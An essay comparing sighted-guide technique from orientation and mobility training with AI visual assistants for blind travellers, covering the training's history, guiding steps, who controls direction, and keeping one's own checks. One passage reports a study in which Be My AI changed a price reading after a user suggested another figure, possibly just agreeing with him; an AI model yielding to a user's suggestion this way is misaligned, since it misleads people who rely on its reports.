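# Sighted-guide technique as a model for how far blind people should rely on AI descriptions of their surroundings

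## How a sighted guide and an AI visual assistant each convey what is ahead

In sighted-guide technique, a blind person holds another person's arm just above the elbow and walks about half a step behind. It is also called human guide, because the guide need not be sighted. Blind people learn it as part of orientation and mobility training, which teaches them to know where they are and to move safely. An AI visual assistant is a much newer aid, an app or a pair of glasses that sends camera images to an AI model and speaks a description or an answer. Up to a point, the guide and the assistant do the same job, giving a blind person information about surroundings she cannot see and leaving her to decide what to do with it.

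A blind woman gets out of a taxi at a railway station she has never used. She has a white cane in her right hand and can hear doors opening somewhere in front of her. A passer-by might offer her an arm. She might also hold up her phone and hear an AI description, "There are three steps up in front of you, with a handrail on the right." She then has to decide how far to act on it. She could walk forward and reach for the rail, slow down and feel for the first step with the cane, or take the description as a hint that the entrance is roughly that way and ask someone.

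Reliance means acting on a description as if it were true, for example by walking forward and reaching for a rail it mentions. Trust is an attitude towards the source, and a person can have one without the other. With a train leaving in four minutes, a blind traveller may rely on an app she thinks little of. She may also trust a friend completely and still feel for the kerb with her cane. The cane gives her a check, which is evidence about a description from a separate source. Touch, sound, memory and another person can also serve as checks. A follow-up question about the same photograph cannot, because the same model answers it from the same picture.

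### Where the training came from

Orientation and mobility, or O&M, began as an American effort to rehabilitate soldiers who had lost their sight in the Second World War. *Where Did Our O&M Techniques Come From?* (Sauerburger, 1996) recounts this history from conversations with three men who were there. The army treated many of these soldiers at Valley Forge hospital in Pennsylvania and then sent them to a rehabilitation programme in Avon, Connecticut. Staff at Avon encouraged them to use echoes, changes in the floor surface and the layout of the buildings, and nearly forbade canes. Richard Hoover, who had taught mathematics at a school for the blind before the war, worked at Valley Forge and came to think that echoes were not enough. He experimented while blindfolded and developed a method in which the user swings a light cane in an arc and touches the ground on the side opposite the forward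 foot.

The American Foundation for the Blind's *Dates and Events That Influenced the Development of O&M* dates Hoover's work to 1944 and the opening of a veterans' rehabilitation centre at Hines to 1947. The name "orientation and mobility" did not become common until the 1950s. Boston College started the first university course for instructors in 1960.

Russell Williams, a soldier who had lost his sight after the Normandy landings, became chief of the Hines programme in 1948. He had new instructors practise on one another under a blindfold, and he would ask the one teaching what the other could hear, or whether the cane was close to the wall. Hines also introduced a lesson in which the instructor leaves a learner at an undisclosed spot, and the learner has to work out where he is and get to a meeting place. Sauerburger reports that Hoover at first thought this cruel but later approved of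 it. So the profession's founders were teaching people to collect evidence with their own senses, and a traveller with that training keeps doing so when she takes a guide's arm.

It is less clear who first taught the grip above the elbow. Sauerburger's history covers the cane and the lessons around it, and does not attribute the grip to anyone. But the mobility profession adopted guiding, and mobility specialists and rehabilitation agencies now write the handouts that explain it to the public.

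### Walking with a guide, step by step

The handouts agree on most of the technique and differ over details. *Guide Techniques*, by Lanyi, a mobility specialist in Kentucky's vocational rehabilitation office, is one of the fullest and begins with the offer of help. At the station, the passer-by tells the woman who he is and asks whether she would like assistance. If she says yes, he touches the back of his hand to hers, and she slides her hand up his arm to the elbow. *How to Walk with a Guide*, from APH ConnectCenter, an American information service for blind people, adds that he should not assume she needs help, because blind people typically know where they are going, and that he should ask her, "Where do you need to go?" She may prefer to be guided on a particular side. This is often the side away from the cane, according to the Helen Keller National Center's *Human Guide Techniques*,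 a transcript that covers guiding for both DeafBlind and blind travellers. A guide-dog handler usually holds the harness in the left hand, so the guide offers his left arm.

The blind person holds the guide's arm, so she can let go. Her thumb goes on the outside of his arm and her fingers on the inside, roughly as if she were holding a glass of water. Her grip has to be firm enough to keep contact without hurting him. She keeps her upper arm close to her side and her elbow at a right angle. According to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Sighted Guide Techniques*, this angle leaves her forearm free to move up or down with his arm at a step or a kerb. To keep the angle, people of different heights hold the guide's arm in different places. A small child may grip an adult's wrist, while a tall person with a short guide may have to hold just under the armpit. For someone with poor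 balance, Lanyi describes a support grasp, in which the follower links an arm through the guide's. This brings the two closer together, so they have to walk more slowly.

The blind person walks half a step behind the guide. *Human Guide Technique* (2022), from the VA Blind Rehabilitation Service for American veterans, makes it a full step. Either way, the guide reaches every obstacle first, and the follower has time to react when the guide stops or changes direction. At an ordinary walking rate of two steps a second, half a step gives the follower only a quarter of a second, but this works because the follower doesn't have to wait for the guide to speak.

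When the way narrows, the guide puts his arm behind him, with the wrist at the small of his back. The blind person moves in behind him, slides her hand down to his wrist and straightens her arm, which leaves a full step between them so that she doesn't tread on his heels. He shortens his stride until they are through.

The guide and follower have to cooperate more at doors. The guide says which side the door opens on and whether it opens towards them or away. The Helen Keller National Center's rule is that whoever is on the hinge side holds the door. If that is the follower, she raises her free hand, palm outward, finds the door and holds it as they pass. She may have to change sides first, by moving her hand across the guide's back to his other arm. In Wisconsin's more stable version of the change, they stop completely and she keeps one hand in contact with him throughout. People who are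 steady on their feet can change sides while walking.

At a kerb or a flight of stairs, the guide approaches head-on so that the blind person knows where to expect the edge. APH ConnectCenter tells the guide to stop with his toes near a drop, announce "Curb up" or "Stairs going down", and step forward, leaving her to find the edge with her own toes. If there is a rail, he puts her on that side. In Lanyi's version, she takes hold of the rail before either of them moves, and if the staircase is new to her, she inches a toe forward to the first step. The guide goes first, stays one step ahead, and pauses at the end to tell her that there are no more stairs.

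Instructions for turning round conflict. In Wisconsin's version, the pair stop, the blind person lets go, they turn 180 degrees towards each other, and the guide re-establishes contact. The VA Blind Rehabilitation Service has the blind person keep her grip and follow the guide round, so they never lose contact, though the turn probably takes more room.

The guide also uses touch to show the blind person to a seat. He puts his guiding hand on the back of the chair, and she runs her hand down his arm until she reaches it. With a sofa, he positions her so that the backs of her legs touch the front edge, and she sweeps the cushion with her hand to check for objects. In a row of theatre seats, they sidestep together with the backs of their hands touching. She then seats herself, unless she is frail.

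Finally, a guide who has to go tells the traveller and leaves her touching a wall, a chair or a table, because being alone in an unfamiliar open space can be disorienting, according to the veterans' service. If she knows which wall she is touching, she can set off again much more easily than from the middle of a station concourse.

### What the arm carries and what the voice carries

Lanyi writes that the guide provides information "through specific body movements and concise verbal descriptions". These two channels differ in more than convenience.

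A guide gives some deliberate signals with his arm, such as putting his hand behind his back, which both people have to know in advance. But most of what the follower feels is the guide's ordinary movement as he walks. When he stops, turns or slows down, his arm does too. His arm rises when he climbs a step and moves straight forward when he reaches level ground, so the follower can tell that the stairs have ended. The way he moves to open a door can also show whether he is pushing or pulling it. The Helen Keller National Center tells guides to keep the arm relaxed and hanging down so that the follower can feel small changes. She gets this information continuously, without asking, and can feel it while listening to something else.

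Another difference matters for reliance. When a guide climbs a step, his arm goes up because the ground has lifted him. The arm can still mislead, since a guide may lurch for other reasons, but he can hardly climb a step that isn't there. A sentence about a step is a report, which a person can give whether or not the step exists.

The guide's arm, though, conveys only the ground where the guide has walked, and the follower walks to one side of it. Wisconsin describes the pair as one and a half persons wide, and both APH ConnectCenter and the veterans' service remind guides to watch the follower's side. A short guide may also pass under a low branch that would hit a tall follower. According to APH ConnectCenter, people usually need training to follow a guide's movements well enough to anticipate steps, especially if they have some useful vision.

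The guide conveys the rest in speech, including which way the door opens, what is written on the sign, who else is in the room, and which way the chair faces. The handouts differ on how much a guide should describe. Lanyi recommends giving only the essentials, with no running commentary unless the follower asks, and warns against phrases such as "over there". The veterans' service asks guides to be as descriptive as possible, especially in unfamiliar places. A follower may want a list of the shops in a station she has never visited, but would have little use for one in a station she knows.

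On stairs, the traveller gets the same information through speech and touch. The guide says that there are steps down and pauses, his arm drops, and her toe or cane finds the edge. If he says "up" by mistake, she will probably know before she puts her weight on a step. The guide can also convey a good deal without speaking. In the Helen Keller National Center's instructions, he signals ramps, stairs and changes of surface through his pace, pauses and arm movements, and in unfamiliar places he can use his hand to bring the traveller's to the railing.

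### From camera image to spoken sentence

The blind user of an AI visual assistant must point a camera at the surroundings. The app sends the image to a multimodal model, a neural network trained on pictures together with text. Software turns the image into lists of numbers. The model uses those numbers and the words of any question to compute which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The phone then reads the answer aloud.

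Be My AI is an AI visual assistant within Be My Eyes, an app that began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first publicly available system of this kind made for blind users and gives its release date as 25 September 2023. The user takes a photograph, the app sends it to OpenAI, whose model writes a description, and the text appears on the phone. According to the company's help page, *Using Be My AI*, the model composes its reply word by word but the app delivers it all at once, which suits screen readers, the software that reads the display aloud. Longer descriptions therefore take longer to arrive. If the picture is blurred or badly centred, the app prompts the user to take another. The user can also ask whether a particular object is in the frame.

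Users often go beyond the first description. Tapping "Ask more" opens a chat where they can ask questions or, according to Be My Eyes' *Be My AI*, add pictures from other angles. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 users and collected 50 descriptions, some from the participants and some from social media. Of the 50, 21 came with follow-up questions, but people choose what they post, so that share doesn't show how often users ask them in everyday use. The interviews are more informative, with participants describing how they got a general account of a scene when they wanted one particular thing in it, and had to steer the model there by asking. A sighted guide who has asked "Where do you need to go?" already knows what the blind person wants to find, while the model has only the picture and whatever the user has typed or said.

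Live video requires less stopping and starting than photographs. The user leaves the camera running and talks, and the assistant answers about what is currently in view. This is closer to a companion's commentary, but the user still has to keep the camera pointed at whatever she needs described.

### What the makers offer in late 2026

The newest of the live services is Guided Vision, a mode of Google's Gemini Live assistant for blind and low-vision people, which Google announced in *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026). It describes what the camera shows and, if the view is poor, may give spoken instructions to pan right, tilt down or step back. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the mode went live on 1 October for phones with Android 9 or later, and lists reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud and describing an unfamiliar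 room among its uses. Google developed it with Aira, a company whose trained staff assist blind people by video, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part. Google also has an older app, Lookout, which it presents as a way to identify nearby objects, sort mail and unpack groceries.

Meta builds its assistant into Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* describes a setting called Detailed Responses, which gives fuller descriptions of objects, colours and surroundings, and Live AI, which keeps a conversation going without a wake phrase before each question. The wearer can also call a Be My Eyes volunteer by voice. It matters to a cane user that the glasses leave both hands free and that their speakers, as Meta notes, do not cover the ears. A phone takes up a hand that could hold a rail or a guide's arm.

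Be My AI remains limited to still images. According to its help page, it doesn't support video or hands-free use, so people who call Be My Eyes by voice from Meta's glasses reach a volunteer, not the AI. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* reports that Seeing AI users can request richer scene descriptions and ask questions about a document they have scanned, such as the price of an item on a receipt. Apple (2026) announced a change to VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, that lets users press a button, ask about what is in the viewfinder and follow up. Envision (2026) is working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description and visual question answering on the phone itself. Be My AI needs an internet connection, so in an underground station without a signal, a model on the phone could provide an answer when Be My AI could not.

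Makers of these tools differ on what they should be used for. Google warns in a footnote to its announcement that Guided Vision can make mistakes, is not a mobility aid, and should not be used for navigation or obstacle detection. Be My Eyes tells people not to use Be My AI to read medicine doses or for "other safety issues". Meta writes on its page of glasses that "help you navigate" and puts "Confidence in every step" above its introduction. That may be only advertising language, but a new user could easily take it literally. Under Google's rule, a user should rely on a cane to detect the steps at the station entrance. Wisconsin, by contrast, makes a human guide responsible for the follower's safety at all times, from slight irregularities underfoot to obstacles at head height.

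### Speech without the arm

These products communicate with the traveller only through speech. They can supply much of what a guide would say, and sometimes more, such as the text of a departure board, the layout of a concourse or the colour of the line she wants, even when there is no passer-by to ask. They have no equivalent of the guide's arm. Guided Vision's instructions to pan or tilt are meant to get a better picture, and "step back" is advice about the camera's position, which doesn't mean the ground behind her is safe. A remote human helper, who watches the camera and talks, can't offer an arm either.

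The first problem with the app's description is timing. The sentence about the three steps and the handrail has fifteen words, so at 150 words a minute it takes six seconds to hear. A blind person walking at two steps a second would take twelve steps in that time. Many blind people listen to synthetic speech much faster than that, but even at three times the speed she would take four steps before the sentence ended. When a guide says "Curb up", he has already stopped, so she has stopped too. With the app, she has to decide to stand still while she listens.

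A sighted guide walks half a step ahead of a blind person and reaches the kerb first. She also loses this lead when she uses an AI assistant instead. The camera may pick up steps from some way off, but it is in the phone she holds or the glasses she wears, so nothing reaches the steps before she does.

Longer descriptions help with some of this but make some of it worse. A traveller standing by the station wall, working out which way to go, may well want everything Detailed Responses can give her. Lanyi's advice to guides applies more strongly on the stairs, where each extra clause delays the information she needs.

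The users Xie and colleagues interviewed had run into this problem. Be My AI gave them no real-time feedback, so they prompted it further, turned to a person, or relied on their orientation and mobility skills. Live video shortens the wait, but the answer still comes in words. If the woman at the station goes in with her phone but no guide, she will have to find the edge of the first step with her cane.

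## Who decides: the follower's control over direction and help

The woman at the station may decide to take the passer-by's arm after all. She tells him she wants platform 4, and he sets off through the crowd with her half a step behind. He chooses which side of a pillar to pass, and she follows his elbow. If she realises he misheard her and is heading for platform 14, she can stop and let go.

Sighted-guide technique divides control between the follower and the guide. The follower decides whether to accept help and where to go, while the guide does nearly all the moment-to-moment steering. Either can stop the pair: the guide can stand still, or the follower can let go.

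### Taking an arm and letting go of it

*Sighted/Human Guide* (Chamberlain, 2015) describes how a friend or parent can offer help without words, by walking close by or brushing arms with the blind person. She accepts by taking the arm and declines by not taking it. Chamberlain, a travel instructor in Nebraska, leaves the final decision to the follower and lists occasions when even a skilled traveller might accept, such as when she is late for a flight, her cane has broken, or the way to her restaurant table has several twists. Some blind people refuse guides on principle, and Chamberlain thinks they occasionally put themselves in danger by doing so.

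Emergencies are an exception. When danger is close, the guide may have time for only a few urgent words, and in extreme cases he may tell the follower what to do at once and explain why later.

The sighted-guide grip lets the follower change her mind after the walk has begun. Chamberlain tells followers to insist on holding the guide's elbow and not to let the guide hold theirs, because a follower who is holding on can let go whenever she wants, without persuading the guide first. If the guide is holding her, she has to break his grip to get away, which is awkward when he means well. He may also have taken the arm she needs for her cane.

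Mobility instructors teach blind people how to disengage when a stranger takes hold of them. The technique is called the Hines break, which the Colorado Department of Education's *Glossary* of mobility terms defines as a "systematic method of disengaging unwanted or incorrect sighted guide assistance". The definition includes "incorrect" assistance because a traveller may want the help and object only to how it is given. Chamberlain doesn't use the name, but describes what the traveller can do in that case. She politely takes the guide's hand off her elbow, moves to her proper place half a step behind him, takes his arm, and explains that she can follow better this way.

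Letting go of the guide is not always sensible. It may leave the follower lost in the middle of a concourse, and it would be dangerous halfway across a road. If she has lost confidence in her guide, she may have to stay with him until the next kerb or wall.

### Who is responsible for the follower's safety

Instructors disagree about how much responsibility the guide takes on along with the steering. A handout from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services makes the guide responsible for safety at all times, even when the blind person makes a mistake. The guide must support her if she trips and adjust his pace to her needs. She is still responsible for her grip and, unless she is incapable of it, for keeping track of where they are. Either of them may start a change of direction after telling the other.

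VisionAware's *Sighted Guide Video* uses the word "control" in a much narrower sense. In a shopping mall, a guide turns a man around by walking around him while he stands still, keeping contact throughout. The narrator says this "places the guide in control" and spares the man extra movement. The turn also takes up little room. The man gives up control for a few seconds in a tight space, but the video doesn't suggest that he gives up choosing where to go next.

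Chamberlain takes the opposite view to Wisconsin, arguing that by holding the guide's arm, the follower stays in charge of her own safety and relieves the guide of that responsibility. This matters to Chamberlain because most guides are ordinary members of the public, who may walk the follower into a door frame, forget to mention a step, or leave her in a place she doesn't know. The view fits Chamberlain's teaching method, Structured Discovery, a school of cane-travel teaching that stresses the learner's own problem solving. The student leads the instructor to the lesson site, and guiding comes up only when the occasion arises.

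This disagreement comes partly from writing for different readers. Wisconsin is instructing guides, some of whom will be helping people who are frail or can't monitor their own position. Chamberlain is writing mainly for blind travellers and the people who teach them. A pair will be safer if both guide and follower take full responsibility than if each leaves it to the other. But the two views conflict over what a follower should be able to do without her guide. Chamberlain's rule seems better for a capable adult guided by a stranger, because she can't tell whether someone she has just met has read any instructions for guides.

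### The cane and the guide dog

A cane user keeps all four kinds of control but gives up some information. In *Beyond Canes and Guide Dogs*, a review of robots that help blind people find their way, Pohovey, Lusardi and colleagues note that a cane detects only what is close to the user and near the ground. It gives no warning of a hazard at head height.

A guide dog takes over much of the steering. The handler decides where they are going and tells the dog when to turn, and the dog leads her around obstacles. Pohovey and colleagues give the example of a dog that makes small corrections while keeping to the handler's goal of walking straight along the pavement. The handler may never learn why the dog made most of these corrections.

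Trainers also teach guide dogs intelligent disobedience, which means refusing an unsafe command. If the handler says "forward" as a car approaches, the dog stays where it is. The dog can refuse that movement but doesn't choose the destination. The handler can listen again, feel ahead with her foot, and repeat the command or choose another way. She usually loses only a few seconds when the dog is wrong to refuse, but if it always obeyed, she would have an accident when she misjudged the traffic. The emergency exception for human guides has a similar justification, except that the guide can explain himself afterwards.

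An AI visual assistant can say "stop", or say that it can't tell what is ahead, but it can't physically hold a blind person back as a guide dog can by standing still.

### A device that shares the steering

Researchers have tried different ways of dividing control between a blind person and a machine. *Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers* (Ranganeni, Sinclair and colleagues, 2023) describes Glide, a small wheeled base on a pole with a handle, weighing about three pounds. The wheels can steer and brake but have no motor. The user pushes Glide in front of her and feels the floor through the handle, while a camera and other sensors detect obstacles. She sets the pace, and Glide stops when she stops pushing.

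Nine blind or low-vision people tried two modes in an office building. In the Glide-directed mode, the researchers had chosen the destination. The participant pushed, and Glide steered along a planned route, vibrated in the hand two metres from the goal and braked on arrival. In the User-directed mode, Glide braked at junctions, and an experimenter told the participant which way led to the lounge, the kitchen or the work area. The participant twisted the handle left or right, felt a vibration on that side as confirmation, and walked on while Glide steered to the next junction. To go straight ahead, the participant kept pushing.

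Each participant made three walks in each mode. The researchers counted how often people drifted out of line behind the device or came close enough to a collision for an experimenter to step in. In the Glide-directed mode, the average count fell from 3.3 on the first walk to 1.3 on the third. In the User-directed mode, the average was below one on every walk. Everyone used the User-directed mode second, after practice, and on different routes, so the lower counts don't show that choosing the route made people safer. Ranganeni and colleagues did not set out to compare the modes.

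About three-quarters of the participants felt comfortable with the path in the Glide-directed mode, where Glide chose it, and all of them did in the User-directed mode, where they chose at the junctions. One felt hesitant in the Glide-directed mode because they didn't know where they were going. About 70% trusted Glide to guide them around obstacles in the Glide-directed mode and about 60% in the User-directed mode, but in a group of nine that is a difference of roughly one person. One participant found the User-directed mode harder "because I had to make decisions". Four people said they would use the Glide-directed mode in unknown or crowded places, two would use it all the time, and one would never use it.

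Glide steered in both modes. Apart from the effect of practice, people were therefore more comfortable in the User-directed mode because they chose the direction at each junction or because they heard where each corridor led. The study can't separate these two causes. A traveller probably needs both, since a choice between left and right means little to someone who doesn't know what lies either way.

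### What the user of an AI assistant controls

An AI visual assistant seems to leave all four kinds of control with the user. She decides whether to open the app and where to walk, and she controls her own movement. She can stop listening mid-sentence, which is easier than letting go of a guide's arm and doesn't offend anyone. Makers who warn that their assistants are not mobility aids also leave her in charge of her own safety, as Chamberlain recommends, but they do so whether or not she has been trained for it.

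However, the model determines what she hears about. If it describes the lift in the concourse but omits the escalator beside it, she will probably take the lift. The omission has then affected where she goes, even though nobody has overruled her.

An AI's default description may not suit the blind person using it. *Cripping AI* (2026), a study of AI and disabled people's experience, criticises visual assistants for assuming there is one objective description that every blind user should receive. These assistants often miss details that blind people need, such as the nutrition label on a packet, and many of the measures used to evaluate them reflect sighted people's preferences. Like some of the users Xie and colleagues interviewed, a participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) wanted one item and got the whole scene: "I don't need to know there's a table there."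 People in that study preferred a conversation in which they could redirect the assistant and correct its misunderstandings.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well blind people can control Be My AI's descriptions. In a laboratory, eleven blind adults practised methods such as asking for less detail, stating their goal, and describing what a missing object looked like. They then used the app in daily life for ten days, which produced 363 of the study's 418 interactions.

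The app began each exchange with a general description, and users could not send a question with the first picture. Six of the eleven users saw this as a serious limitation. One of them, who had been looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, said she had a question in mind before she took the picture. In daily life, users entered a median of 10 words per interaction and the app returned a median of 160, which takes more than a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate.

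This is very probably the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani (2026) reported on in October in *AI can describe a picture*. The news report describes the same app, Be My AI, and much the same finding, that it often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. Zamiri Zeraati and three of the four co-authors are at Maryland.

Most participants steered the app by asking ordinary questions, which they found more natural than the laboratory methods. Some found their own methods. One woman told the app she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, and it began to describe where things were relative to nearby objects. Another said her next picture would show her touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. She was using a series of photographs to get something like the continuous direction a guide's arm provides.

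These efforts usually worked. Of the 363 interactions in daily life, 286 were short and gave the user what she wanted. Another 24 were long, with a median of more than ten rounds, and had mixed results. One participant took ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

A user can ask for more about something only if she knows or suspects it is there. One participant tried to read a large restaurant menu and found that the app repeatedly left out whole sections. She could guess the restaurant served desserts, but someone new to a building has no such expectations about what it contains. Another participant started asking about images piece by piece after Be My AI omitted parts it treated as inappropriate. He wanted to hear everything and filter it himself.

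When a user corrects an app, it can be unclear why the app changes its answer. After the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label said $69.99, and the app changed its answer. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had reread the label or merely agreed with him. Being able to talk an assistant into a different answer gives a user influence over what it says, but does little to help her find out the price.

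Asking for less description can also remove something the user needs. The table that was irrelevant to one person's search could be in the way when she walks over to pick the item up. A participant in *Say It My Way* dealt with this by asking whether any cups of liquid were near the soup she was looking for, so that she wouldn't spill one. She had thought of the hazard herself, whereas a human guide is supposed to watch for hazards even if the follower has asked him to talk less.

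Participants also steered the app less in unfamiliar environments and when hurried. They used methods beyond plain questions in 34% of interactions in unfamiliar environments, compared with 55% in familiar ones, and in 46% when hurried, compared with 54% when not. Nearly 88% of the interactions in daily life took place in familiar environments, so the figure for unfamiliar ones rests on 44 interactions at most. The lower figure is still plausible, because at home a user has time to question the app and already knows most of what is in the room. In a strange station, with a train about to leave, she is more likely to accept the description without questioning it.

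### Choosing the destination and obeying every instruction

Suppose the woman at the station asks a live assistant to direct her to platform 4, then turns, walks and stops whenever it tells her to. She chose the assistant and the platform, but is she in control?

Obeying a machine's cues doesn't settle who is in control, since a blind person with a sighted guide also turns whenever the guide does. Following the cues doesn't have to make her less safe, either. Mobilio, an experimental phone app, uses beeps to direct people continuously along a path and around obstacles. According to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, people in early tests who used it with a cane travelled faster and had significantly fewer collisions than with Google Maps and a cane. A blind person can have good reasons to hand over the steering, and she decides whether to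 do so.

Whether she can notice a wrong instruction matters more. If the assistant directs her towards platform 14 instead of platform 4, she may hear an announcement for the wrong train, or remember that platform 4 is up a ramp and notice that she hasn't climbed one. Then she can stop. If she has nothing to compare the instructions with, she is just as free to stop but doesn't know when she should, so the assistant's output determines where she ends up, even though she chose the destination. Constant speech from the assistant may also make such clues easier to miss. One participant in *Say It My Way* would not use Be My AI on the street because it would reduce her awareness of her surroundings.

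This may ask too much when only the destination is at stake. A taxi passenger in a foreign city can't judge the route, but she still decides where she is going. The woman can also leave the route to the assistant and control where she travels, because she can ask someone on the platform which train is due before she boards. But this only works for mistakes that she can discover on arrival and put right. If the assistant tells her to keep walking and the platform ends, she has to find the edge before she acts on the next instruction, so she needs control of each step.

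## Keeping one's own check while being guided

The woman at the station can only stop a guide from taking her to platform 14 if she notices where he is going. Instructors therefore teach people to keep gathering their own evidence while someone guides them.

Above all, Chamberlain tells blind people to keep using the cane while being guided, as if they were travelling alone, because it may pick up something the guide has missed. The guide is watching the way ahead for two people and can easily overlook a broken paving slab on the blind person's side. Blind people should also notice each turn, slope and change of texture underfoot, and remember sounds they could recognise again, such as traffic, a fountain or an echo. When they cross a street, they can ask the guide its name.

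Because the street's name comes from the guide, a blind person can use it as a check only by comparing it with what she already knows. If she remembers that Mill Street comes before Church Street and the guide names Church Street first, one of them has made a mistake or they are walking the wrong way.

Chamberlain wants followers to be especially alert with strangers, such as a taxi driver or a shop assistant, who may not understand their instructions. A follower can judge a passer-by at the station only by the last few steps, without the years of shared walks that help her judge an old friend.

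### Tracking position on someone else's arm

When the woman enters the station, the road is behind her. If her guide turns right, the road is on her right, and if he turns right again, it is in front of her. Psychologists call keeping track of these changes spatial updating. *Establishing and Maintaining Orientation*, a textbook chapter for mobility instructors by Giudice and Long, says that blind travellers do this with the help of sounds, smells and changes in the ground. In a large open space with few such cues, they have to use feedback from their muscles, joints and inner ears to judge how far they have walked and turned, and errors build up. If she misjudges one turn by ten degrees and walks 30 metres, she ends up about five metres from where she thinks she is. She can use the sound of the road to correct the error, as long as she has remembered where the road should be.

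Giudice and Long distinguish knowing a route from knowing a layout. Someone who knows a route remembers a particular path as a series of distances and turns. Knowing the layout, which researchers call survey knowledge, means understanding where places lie in relation to one another, so that a person can work out a path she has never walked.

A blind person being guided can notice a wrong turn if she knows either the route or the layout of the place, but knowing the layout also helps her judge whether the guide is still heading the right way. Suppose she has learned the way to platform 4 as a list: through the doors, up the ramp, left at the top. If her guide turns right at the top, she knows he has left the route, but she can't tell whether he is lost or avoiding a closed passage. If she also knows that platform 4 is on the side of the station furthest from the road, she can follow him and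 listen for whether the traffic gets fainter.

How easily she could have missed an expected landmark also matters. Giudice and Long contrast a change of surface across the whole width of a pavement, which a walker can hardly miss, with a library's book-return box, which stands to one side. If she never feels the change of surface, she has good reason to question the guide. Not finding the box is much weaker evidence, particularly if it stands on his side, where her cane doesn't reach.

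A blind person in a station she has never used knows no route or layout to compare with what she feels, but she can use what most built places have in common. Outdoors, for example, a ramp in the kerb usually means she has reached a street. She can also ask the guide before they set off what they will pass. If he says there is a ramp and then a left turn, she can check for both.

### Chamberlain's lesson in paying attention

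Followers easily neglect their own checks because being guided takes so little effort. Chamberlain warns that a follower who gets absorbed in conversation may end up in an unknown place with no idea how to get back. To show this to students who depend on guides, Chamberlain has designed a lesson in which a mobility instructor causes this problem.

The instructor guides the student to a place the student has never visited, preferably a café or an ice-cream parlour where they can sit and talk. Students with some sight wear a blindfold throughout. On the way, the instructor chats and asks a lot of questions to distract the student. For a more advanced student, the instructor adds a wrong turn or two and some backtracking, or leaves the pavement for a car park or a patch of grass.

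Over refreshments, the instructor asks the student about the route they just walked but doesn't clear up any confusion. They then return to the starting point, either with the instructor guiding again or by a different path. The student then has to find the café alone, while the instructor follows quietly and gives a little help if necessary. The student doesn't have to repeat the original path, with its deliberate mistakes, as long as they reach the café.

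When the student arrives, the instructor praises them, and they discuss how long the walk took and which landmarks the student found that they had missed before. They go back to the start, and the student leads again, probably faster. They repeat this three or four more times. Chamberlain considers the lesson complete when the student can teach the route to another student.

On the guided walk, the student covered much the same ground and could hear the same sounds as on the later walks, but was answering questions and had no need to remember anything. By asking questions in the café, the instructor makes the student aware of this before they have to act on it. However, the improvement on later walks doesn't show that guiding alone makes people inattentive, because anyone notices more on a second visit and the instructor deliberately distracts the student on the first. Chamberlain also gives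 no results from a group of students.

A traveller who listens to an AI visual assistant all the way may likewise arrive knowing what the shops sell but not how many turns she made.

### Working out a position from nothing

Mobility instructors still use the drop-off lesson, the exercise Hoover at first thought cruel, in which a student has to find the way from an undisclosed spot. The Colorado Department of Education specifies in its glossary that the spot is in a familiar area. Giudice and Long place the lesson near the end of training, after the student has learned the landmarks and practised walking between them.

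The student has to work out where she is and which way she is facing. She gathers evidence from the sun, the traffic and whatever her cane touches, forms a hypothesis, and walks far enough to test it. For example, if she is on the north side of the square, she should reach gravel before the next corner. If she doesn't, she has to reconsider her hypothesis.

Giudice and Long illustrate the same reasoning with an imaginary pedestrian, Emily, who notices on a five-block walk that her surroundings no longer match what she expected and suspects she has passed her turning. Her cane finds a row of parking meters, and she remembers that the only meters in the area are one block south and one block east of the turning. She walks north and then west, using the late afternoon sun as a rough compass. While crossing a street, she drifts towards the traffic running alongside her, hears the sound change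 and corrects her line.

A follower needs this skill if her guide leaves her in the wrong place. It also helps while she is still on his arm, because she learns to treat "we are near the ticket office" as a claim she may find to be wrong within the next few steps. But Emily could use the meters only because she already knew where they were. In an unfamiliar concourse, the woman could find a tiled wall and a row of seats and still not know which end of the building she was in.

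### The guide who also had a white cane

Chamberlain tells a story about a blind man who came to a road junction and asked the nearest pedestrian to help him across. The pedestrian agreed, and the man took the pedestrian's arm. He didn't hear the tapping of his guide's long white cane until they had started to cross. They reached the other side safely.

Chamberlain's point is that the man lacked the skill to cross alone and the other blind person had it. The story is also a good test of what makes reliance reasonable. The man knew that somebody was there and had agreed to help, but he seems to have assumed that this person could see. He could have asked, or listened for the traffic alongside him to start moving, but Chamberlain doesn't mention his doing either.

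He did have some grounds for relying on the pedestrian. Most adults waiting at a junction can cross it, and one who couldn't would probably have refused to take him. But that is a reason to rely on pedestrians in general, and it didn't help him tell a careful one from a careless one.

The man can also learn almost nothing from their safe arrival about whether his guide was careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful guide gets a follower across safely 9,999 times in 10,000 and a careless guide 99 times in 100. He should expect to arrive safely with either of them.

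When the man heard the cane, he realised he had been wrong about his guide's sight, but this was no good reason to let go in the middle of the road, because a trained cane traveller can judge a junction by ear. He had correctly believed that his guide could get him across, but for the wrong reason. The crossing went well because the guide was competent, which the man had done nothing to check before he stepped off the kerb. If he takes the next stranger's arm because this crossing went well, he will again be relying on a guide whose competence he hasn't checked.

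### Whether early guiding makes people dependent

The man at the junction is the sort of traveller that Structured Discovery teachers worry about producing. In *Supporting the Emotional Adjustment to Blindness from the Beginning of Cane Travel*, Salisbury argues that instructors should not start by teaching students to walk with a guide. Students who learn an alternative before they learn the cane have less reason to practise with the cane, and the instructor gives them the impression that they would do better in some places to depend on somebody else. Salisbury wants students to feel like drivers in their own lives, and thinks that teaching guiding first makes them passengers. Salisbury adds that students can work out how to hold someone's arm without a lesson, and that they should keep using the cane if they walk with a guide.

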